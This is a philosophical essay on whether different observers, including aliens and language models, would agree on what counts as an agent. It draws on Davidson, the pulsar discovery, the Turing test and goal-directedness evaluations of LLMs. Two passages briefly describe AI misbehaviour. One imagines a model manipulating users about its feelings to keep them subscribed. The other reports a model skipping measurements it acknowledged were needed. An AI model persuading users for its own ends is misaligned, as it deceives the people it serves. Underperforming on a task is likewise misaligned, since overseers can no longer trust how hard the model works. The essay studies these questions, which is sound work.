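Filan raised the further difficulty that a house might have two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* in one direction and the other broadcasting the residents' heart rates in another. Wentworth agreed that the abstractions an observer gets can depend on the direction. They should also depend on the observer's senses, since an observer who can detect only heart rates would summarise the house differently from one who can watch the cartoon.

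In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher accepted that aliens might develop a science and that it would deal with the same world as ours. He still expected it to differ in its formulation, subject matter and concepts, because both nature and the investigators contribute to the result. He therefore rejected the argument that one world must lead to one science. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he went further and presumed that we could not gain intellectual access to the science of remote aliens from our own position.

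An imaginary species called the Krikkits illustrates how much the senses could matter. Futurism reports that the Krikkits learn of their moon and the stars only after building an industrial society and inventing radar and radio. They could not understand a message in pictures, such as the one astronomers sent from Arecibo in 1974.

But the Krikkits do eventually find the stars, and presumably the same stars. Their late start affects when, and perhaps whether, they discover things more than it affects what is there to discover. Rescher's case likewise gives us more reason to doubt that aliens would discover the criterion on their own than to doubt that they would reach the same verdicts with it. Beings who hunt by smell would be slow to think of testing whether a shape takes an efficient path round a barrier. If someone explained the test to them and gave them a way to track the shape, they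 could run it as well as we can.

Aliens might also never write down a criterion of agency, even if they dealt with agents very well. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* points out that the Egyptians built the pyramids without physics as we understand it, using skills they developed through practice and accident. A species of excellent hunters might likewise recognise prey and rivals without asking what the two have in common.

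Whether aliens would draw the same line may depend more on their needs than on their senses. The concept of an agent is useful to a being that has to catch, avoid, trade with or persuade other beings. A species that evolved by natural selection probably had competitors, but competing doesn't always require the concept. A tree, for example, can outgrow its neighbours without it.

Wittgenstein writes in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Just before this, he describes travellers who master the language of a strange country but still cannot understand its people. On this view, understanding what someone means requires sharing a way of life with them as well as knowing their language. Earlier in the book, he says we interpret an unknown language by relying on the behaviour that humans have in common. Aliens might share even less with us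 than lions, which eat, sleep and raise their young as we do.

This is a serious problem for conversation but a smaller one for identifying agents. A zoologist who watches a lion creep towards a zebra knows what it is trying to do, although it has told her nothing. If the lion could talk, she might be baffled by what it said about honour, but she would still have no doubt that it was an agent. The example supports Rescher's pessimism about understanding what aliens mean and think. It counts against shared verdicts about agency only if the criterion requires us to understand what an agent says, or to hold it accountable by standards that we share.

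### Three unusual observers

One way to test how far convergence would go is to imagine observers who differ from us in a particular respect. Suppose a being lives for 8,000 years and does everything a hundred times more slowly than we do:

| Event | Time it takes | How long it would seem to the slow being |
|---|---|---|
| A person picks up a cup | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| The tip of a climbing bean swings round in a circle | 2 hours | 72 seconds |
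| Bacteria adapt to a drug in a fast experiment | 10 days | 2.4 hours |
| A person is born, grows old and dies | 80 years | 9.6 months |

The slow being would not see the person's hand move, but it would see the bean groping for something to climb. It could watch a population of bacteria overcome a drug in an afternoon. Its first clear examples of agents might therefore be beans and bacterial populations, while people would be a blur. But it could slow down films of us, just as we speed up films of plants. Whether the bean changes course when someone moves the pole does not depend on who is watching.

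A criterion that mentions speed could cause a lasting disagreement. Minsky considered the objection that coral animals build on a larger scale than the Egyptians did, and replied that corals do not really solve problems, because speed distinguishes intelligence. He estimated that evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, whereas people took hundreds of person-years. Beings who thought a billion times faster than people could dismiss the Wright brothers as too slow. If "fast" means fast relative to the observer, observers will disagree, although they could still agree about how many years something took.

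A being might also have no individual boundary. Simons's *A Philosophy of First Contact* discusses the novels of Stanisław Lem, who was sceptical of "the myth of cognitive universality", the assumption that we are ready to understand whatever we meet in space. In *Solaris*, scientists study an ocean-like planet that seems to be alive. It remodels the instruments they lower into it and never reacts the same way twice. In *Fiasco*, a man searches a planet for its inhabitants and realises too late that they are the mounds he has been walking among.

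The novels *Fiasco* and *Solaris* show how a behavioural criterion might fail to settle whether something is an agent, though they are not evidence about aliens. In *Fiasco*, the explorer does not know which things to test. In *Solaris*, the scientists know to test the ocean but cannot repeat any result, so even the causal test of Kenton and colleagues could not show whether the ocean has unfathomable goals or none.

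The ocean would also have difficulty recognising us as agents, since it has never had a neighbour and might not think to look for separate individuals. In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game*, which Simons also discusses, a hive queen's species attacks humans because it has not recognised them as intelligent.

Minsky gave a reason to think that even the ocean would divide the world into things. The features of a scene with 50 features can combine in 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, ways. A mind that never grouped features into objects would hardly ever see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. The ocean's objects might be much bigger than ours. It could treat Paris as one agent where we see two million. People already have a similar disagreement about whether to count bees or hives. We and the ocean would then agree that something in Paris pursues goals but disagree about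 how many agents there are.

The remaining case is an observer who can predict without using goals, like the Martians who foresee a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. Wentworth's remarks on billiards suggest that such observers could not exist in a world like ours. Each collision roughly doubles any error in an observer's knowledge of the balls' paths. An initial error of a nanometre would grow larger than a ball's width after about 26 collisions, and measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only ten collisions. The observer is also part of the universe, and her head has too few atoms to record the state of all the others.

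So real observers have to rely on summaries, but those summaries don't have to mention goals. A being with an enormous memory could store what usually follows what, and predict that the zebra will run because zebras have always run. Like Bo's lookup table, this memory would be no help when a zebra met something new. A being that lived on sunlight, with no predators or rivals, might never need to predict an animal, but it would also have had little reason to become intelligent.

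### Whether we could recognise a wholly different scheme

These observers differ from us in ways we can describe. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson argued that it makes no sense to suppose that an alien's whole way of dividing up the world could be so different that we could not describe it. He equated having a conceptual scheme with having a language, so two schemes differ completely only if neither language can be translated into the other. But we can recognise noises or gestures as a language only if we can interpret at least some of them. Davidson concluded that any evidence that we could never translate an activity would also be evidence that it was not speech.

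Davidson considered an indirect way to recognise a language we cannot translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian. They might then assure us that Plutonian is a language. Davidson replied that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating. If one of them seemed to tell us that he was translating sounds that meant nothing to us, we would start to wonder whether we had understood him.

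Davidson also argued that conceptual schemes cannot differ radically even in part. To interpret a stranger, we have to work out at the same time what she believes and what her words mean, and we can do this only by assuming she is right about most ordinary things. Suppose linguists want to know whether the alien word "zib" means "agent". If the aliens apply it to themselves, to people and to dogs, but not to rocks, the linguists will translate it as "agent". If the aliens apply it to rocks and puddles but not to anything that moves, the linguists will decide it means something else.

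The linguists will therefore report that aliens agree with us about the clearest cases, but their method of translation guarantees this result. The result doesn't show whether most alien species have a word like "zib", or whether they classify thermostats as we do, since the linguists could allow them to differ from us there. Davidson wrote that if we cannot make sense of saying that schemes are different, we cannot make sense of saying that they are the same either, so he did not claim to have shown that everyone shares one scheme.

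His argument is more convincing about what we could detect than about what could exist. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), imagined people who could never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and if no one else existed, nobody could tell them they were missing anything. There would still be something they could not understand. We could be in the same position relative to some possible alien, even if we could never point to an example.

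Floridi and Sanders reply that, even if Davidson is right about languages, his argument doesn't apply to levels of abstraction, because the user of a level need not speak. They say that animals, plants and measuring instruments all deal with the world at some level of abstraction, which in a thermometer is built in. They compare a level to an interface, where separate systems meet and act on one another. Users can sometimes change their interface or adopt another, but this does not make the old and new interfaces translatable into each other.

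They add that access can be one-way, since an adult can take up a child's view of the world but a child cannot take up an adult's. A bat's information about the world overlaps too little with any human's to be translated well. If some levels are closed to some observers in principle, aliens could distinguish agents from non-agents by observables that we could never use.

Floridi and Sanders are right that nothing guarantees a translation between two sets of observables. Their wine example shows that levels can be untranslatable, but not that they can be inaccessible, because one person can both taste a wine and buy it. The bat is a better example of an inaccessible level. Even so, biologists listening with instruments have learned a lot about which insects bats hunt and how bats find them, so we can know what a bat is pursuing without knowing what its world is like.

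A version of Davidson's point about recognition also applies here. If aliens sorted things by observables we could not detect, we might notice that they treated some things differently from others, but that alone would give us no reason to think they were separating agents from non-agents. They might be separating edible things from inedible ones. We could identify their distinction as one about agency only if it matched ours in many cases or played a similar part in their lives, for instance by guiding whom they bargained with.

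### The first pulsar

Astronomers once had to decide whether a signal from space came from an agent. On 28 November 1967, Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, made a detailed recording of a faint radio source she had noticed that summer. The recording showed pulses about 1.337 seconds apart, each lasting about 0.04 seconds. No known star pulsed like this, and the pulses were regular enough to resemble a beacon. Bell and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, half-jokingly called the source LGM, for "little green men".

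They first had to rule out interference from Earth. The source kept its place among the stars, rising about four minutes earlier each day as they do, and a second telescope also detected it. The lower radio frequencies in each pulse arrived slightly later than the higher ones, as happens when radio waves cross thin gas in space, and the size of the delay showed that the source was far outside the solar system.

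Hewish then looked for signs of a planet. If the senders lived on one, its motion around their star would alternately squeeze and stretch the gaps between pulses:

ΔP / P = v / c

Here P is the time between pulses, ΔP the largest change in it, v the planet's speed towards or away from us and c the speed of light. If the planet moved at 30 kilometres per second, as the Earth does, the time between pulses would change by up to one part in 10,000, or about 0.00013 seconds. Over several months, this would make the pulses arrive minutes early or late. Hewish found only the effect of the Earth's own motion.

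Just before Christmas, Bell found a second source in a different part of the sky, with pulses about 1.2 seconds apart. Two civilisations were unlikely to be signalling to the Earth in the same odd way at the same time, whereas a new kind of star would naturally have more than one example. Two more sources followed within weeks. During 1968, astronomers came to accept that the sources were rotating neutron stars, the small, dense remains of larger stars, which sweep a beam of radio waves past us like a lighthouse. This theory predicted that the pulses would slow down very gradually, and observers soon found that they did.

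A steady pulse does not adjust to anything, so it lacks the pattern that Walsh looks for in agents. The astronomers still suspected an agent, partly because people build clocks, radar and lighthouses. Aliens who had never built a beacon might have thought of a star straight away.

The evidence that overturned the suspicion depended much less on who was observing. Any astronomers with a radio telescope and a clock could have timed the pulses, looked for a planet and found more sources, whatever they had first imagined. But this evidence only concerned where the pulses came from and what could produce them. No human could test whether a sender would respond, since the pulsar is probably about a thousand light years away and an answer would take some two thousand years, though the being that lives for 8,000 years could have sent a message and waited.

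## Artificial systems that copy human behaviour

A language model, a program trained to continue text, resembles a person because its makers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing, whereas a pulsar resembles a beacon by coincidence. In human writing, people say what they want, make plans, meet obstacles and try again. A model trained on it can therefore show many of the usual signs of agency whether or not it pursues any goals, a problem that does not arise with bacteria or aliens.

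### The seagull test

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagined a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows. Two philosophers there try to define flight and fail, because thrown pebbles also move through the air, balloons also stay up, and penguins also have wings and feathers. They devise a test instead, tracking a real seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another. They can run any experiments they like, and they certify the machine only if they can never tell which is which. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, bats and hummingbirds, because only something that flies like a Nordic seagull can pass.

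French criticised Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is the person. Turing proposed it because he thought the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. French agreed that anything that passed would be intelligent. But he thought only something that had lived as humans do could pass, and that the test therefore detects only "culturally-oriented human intelligence". In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he called the test too anthropocentric to be a reasonable test of intelligence in general.

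Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), also treats Turing's test as a test of agency, because thinking is something one does. Wong asks why resembling one paradigm agent should be the standard. Most criteria of agency use paradigm cases to check a rule. The seagull test has no rule, so its verdicts depend entirely on the example the islanders started with.

French supported his claim with questions that seem to need a human upbringing to answer. A judge might ask how plausible "Flugly" is, from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. English speakers tend to like it for the bear, perhaps because it reminds them of "snugly" and "cuddly", but not for the star. The judge could also ask how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. She would then compare the answers with those of people she had polled beforehand. French thought nobody could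 program all the necessary associations into a machine.

French may have underestimated how many of these associations people had written down. In 2001 Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could answer subcognitive questions by counting which words occurred together on 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* replied that the program failed even on easy ones, because it ignored context and the relations between words. Language models take account of context and learn from far more text. Wong reports a 2024 experiment in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. The judges did not use French's lists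 of invented words, so these results do not refute him directly. But they make it less plausible that a machine needs physical experiences, such as falling off a bicycle, to pass for a human.

Copying is also a problem for the part of Turing's proposal that French accepted. Suppose an islander trains a computer on years of radar recordings of seagulls and connects it directly to the second screen. The dot on the screen circles, dips and swerves like a gull. The computer passes the test without flying, while the helicopter, which does fly, still fails.

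### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass any conversational test of a fixed length, but that he thought would be no more intelligent than a toaster. Its programmers write out and store every sensible conversation that would fit into, say, an hour. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

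Block's machine could discuss a holiday plan, revise it on learning that a train was cancelled and return to it half an hour later. It extends Bo's lookup table for the grid to conversation. If the judge told it that its actions now had different effects, it would respond appropriately, because the programmers had stored a reply for that case. Orseau and colleagues' comparison would favour calling it an agent, since a goal and a planner make a much shorter description than the table. Any criterion based only on what a system does in a fixed period must therefore treat the machine and a person alike.

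Someone could accept this and call the machine an agent. Anyone who refuses must appeal to something other than its behaviour, such as the fact that its programmers made every choice in advance. Kenton and colleagues could say that the programmers and the table together form an agent, as they say of the thermostat and its designers.

No one could build the machine, however. If the judge types 1,000 characters from a set of 30, the number of things she could type is:

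30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that passing a long enough test would be good evidence that a machine was not looking up its answers in a table. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to store a table that large, so any machine that passes must have a more compact way of producing its answers. Language models do, since they are far too small to store a reply to every possible message. But a compact method of predicting what people write need not be a method of achieving anything.

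### The gaming problem

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that the language model LaMDA might have feelings. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discussed the case in an essay for Aeon. In a passage reproduced by York University's news site (YFile, 2023), they point out that LaMDA's training data contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. We should expect it to produce believable descriptions whether or not it has feelings. Andrews and Birch call this gaming, but they do not suppose that the model intends to deceive anyone or has any intentions at all.

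The same signs could mean that a system is sentient or that it has learned how to persuade us, according to Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*. Birch told IEEE Spectrum, in *Worry About Sentient AI*, that researchers who study mice do not have this worry, because a mouse does not know everything that humans find persuasive.

Schwitzgebel and Pober give a more general version of the argument. A wasp's stripes are good evidence of a sting, but a hoverfly's are not, because the hoverfly has stripes that protect it from birds by making it look like a wasp. They think that if we met aliens who had built cities and spaceships, we should presume the aliens were conscious, since it would be a strange coincidence if humans were the only conscious builders of such things. The same behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness in a robot that engineers designed to resemble us. Schwitzgebel and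 Pober conclude that resemblance is a poor reason to attribute consciousness to such a robot, but they leave open whether it is conscious.

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Let H be the hypothesis that something is conscious and S the signs that we observe:

odds of H after seeing S = odds of H before × P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

Suppose we start with even odds that a being is conscious, and that 90% of conscious beings show the signs. If only 1% of unconscious aliens would show them, seeing the signs raises the odds to 90 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If 80% of unconscious mimics would show them, the odds rise only to 1.125 to 1, or about 53%. These numbers are invented, but for any mimic, the probability of showing the signs without being conscious, P(S | not H), is large.

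*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that if a mimic matched a human on every empirical measure, it would be inconsistent to treat the two differently on the basis of their performance. This is right if performance is all we know. But we usually also know how the mimic came to exist, and this is evidence too, just as finding one of two identical banknotes in a forger's suitcase is a reason to treat it differently from the other.

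### Whether a goal can be copied

These arguments are about sentience and consciousness, which behaviour can at most indicate. But if a behavioural criterion of agency is correct, the right kind of behaviour makes something an agent, even if it learned that behaviour by copying. Similarly, a program that learned chess by copying masters, and now beats new opponents in positions no master ever reached, plays well. A system that copied how people change their means to reach the same end would meet the criterion if it did so in circumstances that the record of human behaviour did not cover. One could still object that the goal was not the system's own, as people do about the thermostat.

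Most copying is less thorough than this. If a model writes "I am determined to finish", that is almost no evidence of determination. Looking for a backup when a file is missing is some evidence, but people have often written about doing this, so the model might be repeating a familiar sequence. A better test would use a situation in which the familiar sequence does not help achieve the goal.

Another kind of gaming is evidence for agency. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that keeps returning to its own feelings, whatever anyone asks it to write. They argue that a system needn't be sentient to try to convince us that it is, because persuading users could serve many objectives, such as keeping them subscribed (LSE, 2023). This explanation still requires the system to have goals, because a system that selects its words to serve an objective is pursuing that objective. So gaming counts against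 agency only when it results from copying alone.

How a model was trained therefore matters. Training a model to continue human text rewards it for resembling that text. Developers usually then use reinforcement learning to reward solutions that work, such as code that passes its tests, and answers that people approve of. Rewarding approval can make a model more persuasive. The argument from mimicry is weak against an ability that developed because it worked. Wong notes that reinforcement learning seems to give a system its own goals "in some sense".

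Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, asks whether it could make sense to call language models conscious if they are "mere" simulacra of human behaviour engaged in role play. He also imagines that explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon, and scientists eventually discover an alien agent inside and arrange for people to interact with it. People would have to work hard to discern any purpose in the cube, but once they did, they could rule out imitation of humans. Imitation is hard to rule out for language models, even though it is easy to discern a purpose in them.

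### How hard a model tries

Researchers who measure whether language models pursue goals have usually supplied the goal themselves. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They wanted to separate this from ability, since a poor chess player can try as hard as a good one. Their score is:

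GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres for one measurement and 0.8/√16 = 0.2 centimetres for the average of sixteen. To estimate R*, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and then simulated the towers it could build with that accuracy.

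For example, suppose two blocks picked at random from a set of five make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. If a model's estimates are good enough to build towers of 17 centimetres, but it builds towers of 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Some tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model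 to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, so the score seems to reflect a stable property of each model. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the scores can't be used to judge current systems.

A low score does not mean that a system is not an agent. A person who got bored and measured each block only once would score below 1, while a thermostat that used its full capacity to keep a room at 20°C would presumably score 1. The score is based on the height of the tower, the results of the smaller tasks and a goal that the researchers chose. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that seems lazy may be pursuing brevity. It may also have learned to make less effort from human writing, which includes many people who don't check something again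 even though they know they should.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead consider whether a system's choices would be nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. As with MacDermott and colleagues' measure, an observer who does not know the system's goal has to choose which goals to try. A system could do well on this measure and badly on Everitt and colleagues', or the reverse.

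### A key without a door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to distinguishing whether a system is pursuing a goal or repeating a familiar sequence. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, some open and others full of walls, and ran the model ten times on each. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

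They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. On another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key.

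Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. People who play such games might also pick up a key just in case, so the detours do not show that the model lacked a goal. But if this suggestion is right, a human custom influenced how the model pursued any goal it had. Researchers could test this by keeping the rules the same but calling the key a "blick" and the door a "gronk". French used invented words to reveal a person's cultural associations, whereas this test would use them to help remove such associations. If the detours then stopped, the associations of the word "key" would be their likely cause.

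Arghal and colleagues also trained a separate small network, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity what each square contained. The probe was right about 75% of the time before the model reasoned about its move, and 60% afterwards. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the grid that the probe recovered, so the model may often have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map of the grid. But the model had only four moves to choose from, so some of these matches would occur by chance. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so it is uncertain whether the model uses the map that the probe recovered.

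### Language models as judges of agency

Language models are not human, but they may not provide the independent observer that the argument about aliens lacked, because they have learned from people what a chase is and which movements suggest one. If we showed a model Heider and Simmel's film and it described the large triangle as a bully, we would learn little, because psychologists and journalists have described the triangle that way since 1944 and the model could be reciting them. A new film would remove that risk, but the model would still interpret the movements using what it had learned from people.

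A model that learned from human behaviour would also have learned our mistakes. Wong takes Heider and Simmel's result as a sign that people attribute agency too readily. If so, the model should do the same, and its agreement with us would not be evidence that we were both right.

Asking more models would not help much. If the errors of any two of n observers have a correlation of r, together they are worth about this many independent observers:

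n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the models' judgements correlate at r = 0.5, a thousand models are worth about two independent ones. A program that had learned only from films of leaves, rivers and animals, without any human descriptions, would be a more independent judge, comparable to a chick hatched in the dark. If it grouped the animals together because that helped it predict what they would do next, this would be some evidence for independent discovery. Humans would still have chosen the films, though, and people tend to film things that interest them.

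### Rules that change with use

Since a mimic can copy outward signs, several writers propose looking for something harder to copy. Birch wants to find "deep computational markers" of sentience beneath a model's surface behaviour, though he says he does not have the solution. Wong thinks we would stop calling a system an agent if we discovered that nothing in its architecture could plausibly support that description. Wong also cited ChatGPT's poor performance on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as a behavioural reason for doubt. That reason is now much weaker, since OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the puzzles in December 2024, and 87.5% with more computation.

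Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems by how they turn an input I into a response R:

| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t), with no memory | Resistor |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)], where T is fixed but can involve memory | Memristor, whose resistance depends on past voltage |
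| III | R(t) = T_t[I(t)], where each response helps to determine the next T | Memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity |

Each rule also has a term for random noise. They think only systems in Class III can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough. They reject the view of Abel and colleagues because they think it would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system.

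Kagan and colleagues' own classes also seem to depend on a frame. They put the memristor in Class II because, although its resistance changes as it operates, the law that governs the change stays the same. The self-adjusting memristor has two further quantities, its sensitivity and its bias, which also change according to fixed equations. If we count these as part of its state, its law never changes either, and it belongs in Class II. The pendulum and the spam filter raised the same difficulty, and language models raise it too. The numbers that a model learned in training normally stay fixed during a conversation, but everything it writes becomes part of its next input. We can describe this as a change in either its state or its rule.

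Kagan and colleagues could reply that a rule is whatever changes much more slowly than the responses. The self-adjusting memristor adapts more slowly than it responds, and the ratio between the two speeds would be the same for an observer who lived 8,000 years. Kagan and colleagues would still have to say how large the ratio must be.

Thermostats do not fit the scheme neatly. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" for controllers that switch fully on or off. The "thermostat" they simulate switches at regular intervals whatever its input, so it behaves more like a heater on a timer. They also want a stricter criterion partly because most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. This is an appeal to a paradigm case, as described in premises 2 and 3 of the argument from naming.

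The method also relies less on a device's internals than the paper's criticism of behavioural definitions would suggest. To tell the classes apart, the researchers feed each device a regular wave and plot its output against its input. The thermostat's points fall on two straight lines, the memristor's trace the same loop repeatedly, and the self-adjusting memristor's loop drifts. These differences are visible without opening the device. The method is therefore a behavioural criterion with carefully chosen observables, and observers who used the same inputs and the same definition of "state" should get the same results.

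### Systems that rebuild themselves

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, look for a different kind of internal fact. They object that if a system is an agent whenever an observer can identify a state it prefers, nothing distinguishes its own norms from a purpose someone else gave it. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but their stability has different sources. A cell replaces its worn-out enzymes using other enzymes that it also makes, whereas somebody has to replace a thermostat's spring when it wears out.

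They distinguish four conditions that other writers often run together:

- *Autonomy* is regenerating, from within, the structures that keep the system going, while taking in material from outside.
- *Goal-directedness* is maintaining oneself in a way that favours staying viable.
- *Agency* is using an internal form of anticipation to regulate one's exchanges with the environment.
- *Open-endedness* is being able to rebuild the norms and measurements that define what staying viable will mean in future.

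On this view a system can be autonomous or goal-directed without being an agent. *E. coli* may show anticipation. As it passes through the gut, it usually meets the sugar lactose before another sugar, maltose. In 2009 Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported that lactose partly switches on the bacterium's genes for digesting maltose before any maltose has arrived.

A language model seems to lack autonomy in this sense, because people make and repair the chips it runs on. No amount of training on human text would change that, just as learning to describe how a cell repairs its membrane does not give a model a membrane. Criteria of this kind therefore handle the gaming problem much better than a conversational test does.

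They do not avoid the argument from naming as easily. López-Díaz and Gershenson begin by asking what distinguishes living things from non-living ones, so their first examples are organisms. Wong describes this as the usual way to study the architecture of agents. Researchers pick some systems that clearly are agents, see how they work and generalise. Someone who began with firms or chess programs might not think to check whether a thing replaces its own parts.

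Observers also choose what to record inside a system, just as they do outside it. Arghal and colleagues chose to have their probe look for walls, open squares, the goal and the model's own position. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that the causal roles in their theory are assigned within an explanatory model and can change with the scale and with what one wants to explain. People's customs may influence which of these things they look for but not what they find. For example, an alien chemist with a different word for cells could still establish that a cell makes its own enzymes.

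It would still be unclear where to draw the system's boundary. Suppose a language model ran a data centre whose robots mined the ore, made the chips and replaced the ones that wore out. The model could not rebuild anything without the robots, which would need its instructions on what to build. The data centre, robots and mine together might meet the condition for autonomy, but observers who agreed about every repair could still disagree about whether the language model met it.
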